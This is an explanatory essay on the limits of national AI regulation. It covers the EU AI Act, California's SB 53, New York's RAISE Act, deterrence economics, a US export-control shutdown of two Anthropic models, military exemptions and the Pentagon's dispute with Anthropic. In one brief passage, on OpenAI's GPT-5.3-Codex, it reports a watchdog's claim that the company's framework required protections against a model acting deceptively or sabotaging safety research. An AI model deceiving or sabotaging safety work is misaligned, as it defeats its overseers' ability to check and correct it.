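# Why national AI regulation may not bind governments, criminals and wealthy individuals

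## The claim and the rules it concerns

Governments regulate artificial intelligence mainly by placing duties on the companies that develop AI systems and offer them to the public. China, the European Union and several American states have adopted binding rules of this kind since 2023, and the larger developers have published safety rules for themselves. Critics say this approach restrains the wrong people. A company with offices, customers and a share price will usually obey because courts and regulators can penalise it. A foreign army, a ransomware gang or a billionaire with a private data centre has less to fear from them.

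Laid out in steps, the criticism runs:

1. A rule changes what an actor does only if somebody can identify the actor, reach it (through a court, an office, a bank account, a supplier) and impose a cost that it minds paying.
2. Some actors who could do serious harm with AI fail at least one of these tests.
3. National laws and company rules therefore bind the careful and miss the dangerous.
4. So such rules are pointless, or even harmful, since they slow the careful down while everyone else carries on.

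Some form of step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 goes further because it depends on the careful and the dangerous being different people, and a famous company can be careless too. Step 4 also depends on the premise, which critics often leave unstated, that a rule does no good by binding the actors it does reach.

One reason a rule may not bind an actor is that the law exempts it. New York's law on advanced AI applies to a "person", which *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines as an individual, a business or other nongovernmental body. A government agency that trained its own model would have no obligations under the law. A legislature can remove such an exemption, but it may not want to.

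Sometimes a law covers an actor but nobody can enforce it against them. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. But European officials have no power to enter an office in another country, and a developer with no staff or property in Europe can ignore their letters. Lawyers distinguish a state's power to legislate for conduct abroad from its power to enforce those laws there, which is much more limited.

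Sometimes an actor is within reach but breaks the law without anyone noticing. For example, a fraudster in Lyon might run a downloaded model on his own computer. Better detection might help stop him, but adding more legal text would not. Evidence for one of these failures is not evidence for the others, so showing that a law exempts the army does not show whether the police can find fraudsters.

### What a model is, and who can run one

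The AI models these laws address consist mostly of billions of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's output slightly closer to the desired one. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which regulators count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Several laws apply only above a compute threshold, a set amount of training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American firms do it.

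Running a finished model is separate from training it and costs far less. The computer combines the user's request with the weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can do this. A small model fits on a good home computer, while the largest need racks of specialised chips, which a user can own or rent. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on material they choose, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training.

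How the law applies depends heavily on who holds the copy of the model. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers and customers send it requests, so it can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts. Those measures, together with the refusals it trains into the model, are its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. People who run their own copies don't send their requests to the developer, so it cannot monitor or block them, and it has no user accounts to close.

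### What the rules demand, and of whom

The EU's AI Act has the broadest scope. Its duties for general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, conduct tests that include adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of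 the paperwork unless their model is in this upper tier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the upper threshold within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

A "provider" can be a company, a public authority or a private individual, according to the definition quoted in the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The duties apply when a provider places a model on the EU market. This includes offering it for download or through a programming interface, and using it internally if a service to others depends on it or if it affects people's rights in the Union. The duties do not seem to cover a model that its owner trains and keeps for purely private purposes. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping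 before release, according to the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments of July 2026 gave companies more time on other parts of the Act but did not change these duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

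California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The statute, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and comply with it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with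 each new frontier model, and about every three months they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with less revenue owe a shorter report on each release, and the statute's civil penalty applies only to the large developers.

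New York's RAISE Act now closely follows the Californian model, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must register with a new state office and name their main owners. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027; by mid-November 2026, registration was open and the attorney general had announced an enforcement unit, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed similar legislation. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get a model's safety approved before releasing it.

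China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must follow content rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

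The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. Instead, an executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any authority to create licences or permits for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes. Statutes do not always impose penalties either. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure.

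Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None was law on 4 December 2026, when the publication Transformer compared them in "The strongest AI bills yet". All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

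Company safety frameworks came before most of these rules. In a framework, a developer states when it would judge a model too dangerous to train or release, and what protections the model needs. The Californian legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, though their reporting was uneven. SB 53 made frameworks a legal requirement for large developers but left most of the content to them. A framework applies to the company that wrote it and, through the terms of service, to the customers of its hosted models, but not to rival companies or foreign governments.

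Most of these triggers, such as revenue, release and service to the public, are features of a business. Someone who only runs a downloaded model is subject mainly to ordinary criminal law. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that this law already prohibits many harmful uses, such as identity fraud.

### Koonin's version of the argument

The fullest recent statement of the sceptical case comes from Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy who is now at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) distinguishes between regulating the domestic use of AI and regulating the development of ever more capable models. He does not contest rules on use, in areas such as hiring, lending, medical diagnosis, policing and driverless cars, which he regards as feasible and already under way. But development goes on all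 over the world with published methods and commercially available chips, and he writes that "no jurisdiction can unilaterally constrain what capabilities exist." In his view, people who speak of "regulating AI" as a single project make it seem credible to regulate development, when only the regulation of use has earned that credibility.

Three obstacles stand in the way of regulating AI development. Koonin holds that AI work, unlike a uranium plant, leaves no trace that inspectors could detect from outside. He also expects states to keep promises only while doing so is easy, and cites the climate agreements of Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, which fell far short of their ambitions. AI brings military advantage as well as money, so states would be more tempted to break an agreement on it. Open democracies would comply visibly and authoritarian states only if they chose to, so the agreement would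 constrain the competitors of the states it was meant for. Finally, too many people at home would oppose restraint. Most countries could give up nuclear weapons without losing much their citizens would miss, whereas oncologists, farmers and teachers all stand to gain from better AI.

Much of this concerns treaties, but Koonin's comparison with banking bears most directly on national law. Koonin argues that bank supervision works because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, and the supervisor can threaten all three. An AI company that found its supervisor intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across countries or publish its weights. Thousands of developers elsewhere would never come under the supervisor's authority.

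Koonin's division between use and development does not neatly match the ways a rule can fail to bind someone. The fraudster in Lyon is a case of domestic use, which Koonin thinks can be governed, yet the fraudster may well go uncaught. The paper is strongest on actors whom no domestic court can compel and barely covers those whom the law deliberately exempts. It also relies on a generous count of frontier developers, "dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions", which is far more than five to ten American firms. Both counts can be right if many groups train capable models and only a few train the best ones, but much then depends on how quickly the rest catch up. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

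Koonin does not go as far as step 4. He writes that domestic oversight can create transparency and accountability within a country's borders, so it is not pointless. He does oppose rules that slow only Western developers.

Others reject the conclusion more firmly. Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier law to target a handful of large developers, because those firms build the systems whose risks are newest and least understood, and because they think such a law should first help the government and the public find out what the risks are. Their sample trigger, spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, covers any "individual or entity", so it would include a billionaire who spent that much. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to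 keep up. California's legislature knew that SB 53 was narrow. It wrote in the law that it wished to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need a separate law.

Still others accept that national law falls short and propose international remedies. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay written before the EU finished its AI Act, argues that most governments are cautious about regulating because they fear driving innovation elsewhere, and proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Two other Hoover papers, which Koonin summarises alongside his own, also propose different remedies from his. Niall Ferguson calls for a détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control. Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and their colleagues doubt that past arms control offers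 much of a model and propose that a coalition of countries organise a common defence.

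## Why rules bind some companies more than others

A company deciding whether to obey a rule weighs a certain cost against a possible one. Obeying takes staff, testing and sometimes a later release. Disobeying costs nothing unless somebody notices. In the standard economic account of deterrence, a company that cares only about money complies when

C < p × (F + R + M)

C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the authorities catch a breach, and F is the fine. R is the loss of reputation, which lowers a listed company's market value, and M is the loss of market access, meaning sales the company is no longer allowed to make. R and M can overlap, because a company's share price falls as soon as investors expect it to lose a market. To avoid counting that loss twice, R covers only the business that customers, lenders and investors choose to take away.

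Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listed developer is worth $100 billion and that testing a new model properly would cost it $50 million. If it skips the tests, there is a 10% chance that a regulator finds out. It would then pay a fine of $1 million, lose $1 billion (1%) of its market value, and forgo $400 million in profit while one large market is closed to it. The expected penalty is 0.10 × ($1 million + $1,000 million + $400 million), or about $140 million, of which the fine accounts for only $100,000. That is nearly three times the cost of the tests, so the developer runs them, and it would do so at any chance of detection above about 3.6%.

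For a ransomware gang, F, R and M are all close to zero, because a court can't collect a fine from people it can't identify, and the gang has no shares and no lawful sales. Its members can still lose their liberty and money under ordinary criminal law, so how strongly the law deters them depends a good deal on p.

A foreign ministry is in nearly the opposite position. Other governments may know what it is doing, so p could be close to one. But a foreign court has no practical way to collect a fine from it, it has no shareholders, and it isn't selling anything, so the expected penalty is zero even if detection is nearly certain. The ministry may mind sanctions or export controls on chips, but those are foreign policy tools and don't depend on an AI law. Better detection would therefore do almost nothing about the ministry, though it would help against the gang.

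The formula omits some factors even for companies. Some staff follow safety rules because they believe in them, and managers may weigh the costs differently from shareholders, who bear the fine. C can also be much larger than a testing budget when rivals are close behind. If the tests also delayed the hypothetical developer's release by a month and cost it $200 million in sales, even a respectable developer would be better off financially skipping them.

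### What share prices show

Most of the penalty in the example comes from R. To find out whether real companies lose that much, economists use event studies. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then look at the few days around the news of some misconduct:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is its sensitivity to the market, both estimated from earlier trading. If the abnormal fall in the company's value exceeds the fines and compensation, researchers attribute the excess to reputational damage.

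The largest estimates come from accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 enforcement actions that American federal authorities began against companies for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss came from investors learning what the company was really worth, and 9% reflected expected legal penalties. The remaining two thirds was lost reputation, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Companies also had a real chance of being caught. The number of enforcement actions equalled 40% of the number of companies that restated their accounts, or 80% if half of the restatements were innocent, though these are very rough estimates.

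In those cases the company had deceived its own investors. Pollution mostly harms other people, and it seems to do less damage to a company's reputation. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so reputational damage explains little or none of the loss. The sample held 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, extended it to newer cases, and found no significant reputational penalty in either period. Average legal penalties had risen, but they had shrunk relative to the companies' market values.

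*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) compares the fines companies paid with the damage to their reputations. British financial regulators at the time announced a case only once it was over and the fine was settled, so the share price reacted to all the news at once. Out of 341 cases from 2001 to early 2011, the study uses 40 that involved listed companies and had no earlier leaks or other news that could confuse the result. Over three days the shares fell by 1.68% on average, and the reputational part of the loss was nearly nine times the fine.

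The average combines two groups of cases with different results. In the 26 cases where the company had wronged customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products, its shares fell by 2.62%. In the other 14, the company had harmed outsiders, for example by failing to guard against money laundering or to report transactions, and its shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%, even though the fines were slightly larger relative to company value.

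There were only fourteen cases, and the published figures imply a margin of error of more than two percentage points either way, so they are compatible with a real fall of 2%. However, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant and agrees with the pollution studies. It also has a simple explanation. Customers leave a bank that cheated them, but they usually stay when they read that it was careless about somebody else's money laundering.

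Newer and larger studies give less reason to expect big reputational losses of any kind. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) analysed 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance incidents at American listed companies from 2007 to 2020. Shares fell by only 0.08% to 0.12%, and environmental incidents moved prices significantly only when they were severe. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, found no significant market-wide fall after cyber incidents between 2012 and 2022 after correcting for two statistical biases. Data breaches often harm a company's own customers, so even harm to customers doesn't reliably lower the share price.

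A disaster can sharply lower a company's value even when the victims aren't its customers. Muktadir-Al-Mukit cites an estimate that Union Carbide lost 31.5% of its value after the 1984 gas leak at its plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. Some of that fall presumably reflected the lawsuits to come, but everybody also knew whose plant it was. By contrast, if a criminal used an AI model to help attack a hospital, the patients might never learn which model it was, and p would fall along with R.

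### AI harms to outsiders

There is less direct evidence on AI. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that share prices fell. Accuracy failures caused the largest falls, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Large companies lost proportionately less than small ones, which is a problem for an argument that relies on the reputation of very large companies. Armour and colleagues found the same effect of size in British finance.

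Companies' statements to investors point in a similar direction. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would think important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared companies' SEC filings with 1,901 AI incidents to check whether the company involved in each had warned of that type of risk. Companies had done so for 67% of system failures, which include errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Half of all incidents belonged to a type that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

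Two of the cases involve Alphabet, Google's parent company, in November 2024. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings covered. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and the filings didn't cover that type of risk. The 67% figure may overstate how well companies disclose such risks, since almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. Filings show which harms a company's lawyers expect investors to care about, though not whether those harms affect the share price.

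If R is zero for harm to outsiders, the invented developer's expected penalty drops from $140 million to 0.10 × ($1 million + $400 million), or about $40 million. That is less than the $50 million cost of testing, so the developer skips the tests, even though it is as famous and as exposed as before. The catastrophes that frontier AI laws address, such as mass-casualty attacks and large cyberattacks, would largely harm people who are not the developer's customers.

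This weakens the assumption, common among both critics and defenders of national rules, that a valuable company is already under tight discipline. In a research summary for Seattle University, Wehrly explains that legal penalties and lost reputation together should equal the harm an offence does to society, after adjusting for the chance that the offender escapes them. Legal penalties therefore have to be larger where the loss of reputation is small. Armour and his co-authors drew the same conclusion in a column for VoxEU, arguing that fines should be much larger when the victims are outsiders.

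### Which developers have a share price

The stock-price argument also applies only to companies with a share price. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have been listed for years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined them in November 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in an offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the company's value at that price at about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI was still preparing to list in late October, according to the Associated Press' *AI companies are barrelling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX, which was about to go public in June 2026, according to ArcaMax.

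The Chinese developers Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have traded in Hong Kong for years. Two younger companies that specialise in AI models, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax, listed there in January 2026. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and had no listed shares when its R1 model made it famous in January 2025. Shareholders in a company listed in Hong Kong will care about an American or European penalty roughly in proportion to the company's sales in that market, so the listing alone doesn't make the company sensitive to Californian law.

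Unlisted companies also have something to lose, because private investors can refuse the next round of funding and business customers can leave. In May 2026, half a year before its shares began trading, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Shareholders can't always discipline a listed company, either. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so unhappy shareholders can sell their shares but can't remove him.

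A stock market listing also brings a legal duty not to mislead investors, which could matter more than the daily share price. Allmendinger and colleagues note that companies may be liable for material misstatements in their SEC filings and for misleading half-truths. A listed developer that falsely told investors it followed its safety framework might face a case for deceiving them as well as one for breaking an AI law. Of the kinds of misconduct in the accounting study, deceiving investors led to the heaviest market losses. This could indirectly give listed developers a financial reason to consider harm to outsiders, although it would depend on what the company had said and whether investors thought it important.

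### The fines

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's top rate, 7% or €35 million, applies to banned practices such as social scoring. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California's SB 53 gives the state no power to take a model off the market. The state's attorney general can only go to court to seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

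For the hypothetical developer, 3% of turnover is $300 million. With R still at zero, the expected penalty under a European-style law is 0.10 × ($300 million + $400 million), or $70 million. That exceeds the cost of testing, so the developer complies even though its reputation is safe. If the law carried only the Californian penalty and the developer had no market to lose, the expected cost of a single violation would be $100,000.

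Both calculations assume the maximum fine, which regulators seldom impose, and several violations could multiply the Californian figure. Victims can also sue for damages under ordinary law. Even so, $1 million is less than 0.0001% of Anthropic's value at its listing, whereas the British fines in the study by Armour and colleagues averaged 0.15% of the company's value. A fixed cap also shrinks relative to companies' size as they grow, as Brady and colleagues observed with pollution. SB 53 therefore has to rely heavily on publicity, and the event studies suggest that publicity punishes companies least when the victims are strangers to the company.

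### A shutdown within hours

Loss of market access can work much faster than a fine or a falling share price. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

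According to Anthropic's statement from that evening, reproduced in Willison (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, covered the company's foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic went further than the text required because it had no other way to be sure it was complying. It did not wait for a court to decide whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export.

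Access came back in stages. On 26 June the department cleared Mythos 5 for what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", Fortune (2026) reported. 9to5Mac reported that the group included more than 100 American institutions. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the department dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June and that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Fable 5 returned with new safeguards that passed blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic said that researchers from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", the Free Press Journal reported.

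In the formula, p was close to one, because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled or rented and could hardly have hidden that they were still running. The government could also have hurt the company far more than a fine under SB 53 would, since breaking export law can lead to criminal charges and the loss of export rights. R may have mattered too, but not through a daily share price, because Anthropic had filed confidentially for a listing only eleven days earlier and was five months from trading.

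A national government stopped the worldwide use of two frontier models in an evening, using export law that was not written for AI models. This is strong evidence that a government has power over a domestic company that hosts its own models, but not that it has power over anyone else. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have closed its own service but could not have recalled the copies. The speed of the decision is also not evidence that it was right. Customers with no connection to the security concern lost access too, and outsiders could not assess the concern because the government had not explained it.

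### Where exposed companies fell short

The first public test of SB 53 was much less clear-cut. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special protections at that level against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them, which would breach SB 53.

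Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied it was confident it had complied. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but read it as requiring the extra protections only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

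The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI's reading may be correct. But the dispute shows a weakness in making a company's own framework legally binding. The company writes the rule, and if the wording is vague, it can later argue for the meaning that suits it. That lowers p, since a regulator must first prove what the rule required. Publication raises p by giving outsiders documents to compare. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model.

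In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that model providers could sign to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither company broke the law, because providers may demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta's refusal suggests that a share price is not what makes a company cooperative, since Meta was listed while OpenAI and Anthropic were not. Refusing also carried little immediate risk, because the Commission would not have the power to fine model providers for another year.

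A rule's effect on one company can also depend on what it requires of another. Many AI products combine a general-purpose model from one developer with an application that a second company builds on top, such as a tool for summarising doctors' notes. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a mathematical model of this arrangement, which the article's author built with the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari. If the law sets a weak safety minimum for the application company alone, the developer can cut its own safety spending by more than the application company adds. The product then ends up less safe than with no rule at all, even though the application company obeys the law. The remedy in the model is to cover the developer as well. With well-chosen minimums for both companies, safety and performance improved in some of the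 modelled settings, and both companies made more money. The result is theoretical and does not measure the effect of any existing law.

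## Governments that exempt their own military and intelligence AI

Armies and intelligence services often face no penalties under AI laws because legislatures exclude them. New York excluded them through its definition of a "person", and the EU explicitly exempted military and security work.

### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The exemption is in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full in *Article 2 Scope*. Under the first part, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security, even when a state entrusts the work to somebody else.

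The central clause excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose and applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armed forces. It also applies "with or without modification", so an army can buy an ordinary commercial product and use it outside the Act. The words "where and in so far" limit the exemption to the military use itself, so the same product can still be regulated when a hospital uses it.

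The Act normally covers a foreign provider if people in the Union use its system's output, but a further clause exempts the provider if they use that output only for military or security purposes. For example, the Act would not cover an American provider that sold analysis from a system in Virginia to a European defence ministry, as long as the ministry used the analysis only for those purposes.

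The clauses on military use mention AI systems but not the general-purpose models inside them. Under that wording, a developer that sells the same model to hospitals and armies still has legal duties for that model.

According to Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the exemption exists because national security is the member states' own responsibility under the EU treaties and public international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. Under the same recital, the Act applies when a military system is used for other purposes, such as policing, even temporarily. If the police borrow army software that picks out people in drone footage and use it for a week to find a burglar, they must make sure that it complies. A company that sells the software for both military and police use must also make it comply, but the army's military use remains exempt.

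It may be hard to make a military system comply with the EU's AI Act once it moves into civilian use. Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who argues that by then regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected its data or trained the model. No EU institution has the authority to track AI from EU-funded defence projects after the projects end. Two of the projects Besliu describes, worth €18 million and €13.5 million, involve companies that also develop civilian technology. She does not report a case in which a military system entered civilian use without meeting the Act's requirements.

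### Whether the exemption is lawful

The EU's Court of Justice might narrow the AI Act's national security exemption. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that the exemption conflicts with the court's 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net*, on laws requiring phone and internet companies to retain customer data. The court held that a state escapes EU law on national security grounds only when it acts alone. If the state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, the court can review the measure. The AI Act's exemption also covers private entities, and is almost identical to a clause that member states tried to put into a proposed privacy regulation in 2021. Vogiatzoglou adds that the court's case law ranks above the AI Act.

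Vogiatzoglou acknowledges that the conflict is arguable. The laws in the 2020 case forced companies to act, whereas a ministry that buys targeting software does not force the seller to do anything. The objection is stronger where a state makes a company run an AI system on the company's customers' data. EU data protection law would apply then anyway, because the AI Act's exemption does not extend to other laws.

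Governments could also widen the exemption by interpreting national security broadly. Civil society groups fear, for example, that governments will invoke it for border control. The court defines a threat to national security as serious and either present or foreseeable, and distinguishes it from the general, permanent risk of crime and disorder. A supplier can't know in advance which of these its software will be used against.

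Vogiatzoglou nevertheless expects the exemption to have less effect in practice than its wording suggests. Many security agencies lack the money to build their own systems, so they buy from companies that also sell to the police and other civilian customers. Those companies would have to maintain two versions of a product to use the exemption, and may find it cheaper to make one version that complies. The prediction is less likely to hold for large defence contractors, which already build products only for armies.

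### Exemptions elsewhere

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a treaty on AI with a similar exception. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Vogiatzoglou finds this hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. The AI treaty does refer to states' existing human rights obligations, so a state that violated human rights with an exempt AI system would still be liable under the older treaties.

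The White House budget office's April 2025 instructions to US federal agencies on using AI do not cover AI in national security systems. Federal law defines these to include systems used for intelligence or to command military forces, and systems that are part of weapons. China's Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public, so even without a military exemption they do not cover a model that an army laboratory builds for its own use.

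### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When the law exempts a government, the only AI-specific rules it faces may be its suppliers' terms of service. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, showed how far such terms can restrain a government. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed.

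American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model or enforce the terms by technical means. Once installed, the model was a fixed copy that the company could not alter or shut down.

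In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It believed Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and it argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". The surveillance argument was an objection to the "all lawful uses" terms themselves, because they would prohibit only what the law already prohibits. Where AI laws exempt the military, such terms restrict it only as far as older laws do.

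On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept that term. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its models without the restrictions. A court later pointed out that he had threatened to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential to national security.

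Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court. Anthropic went to a federal court in California to challenge the designation made under section 3252, a defence procurement law. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security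 Act.

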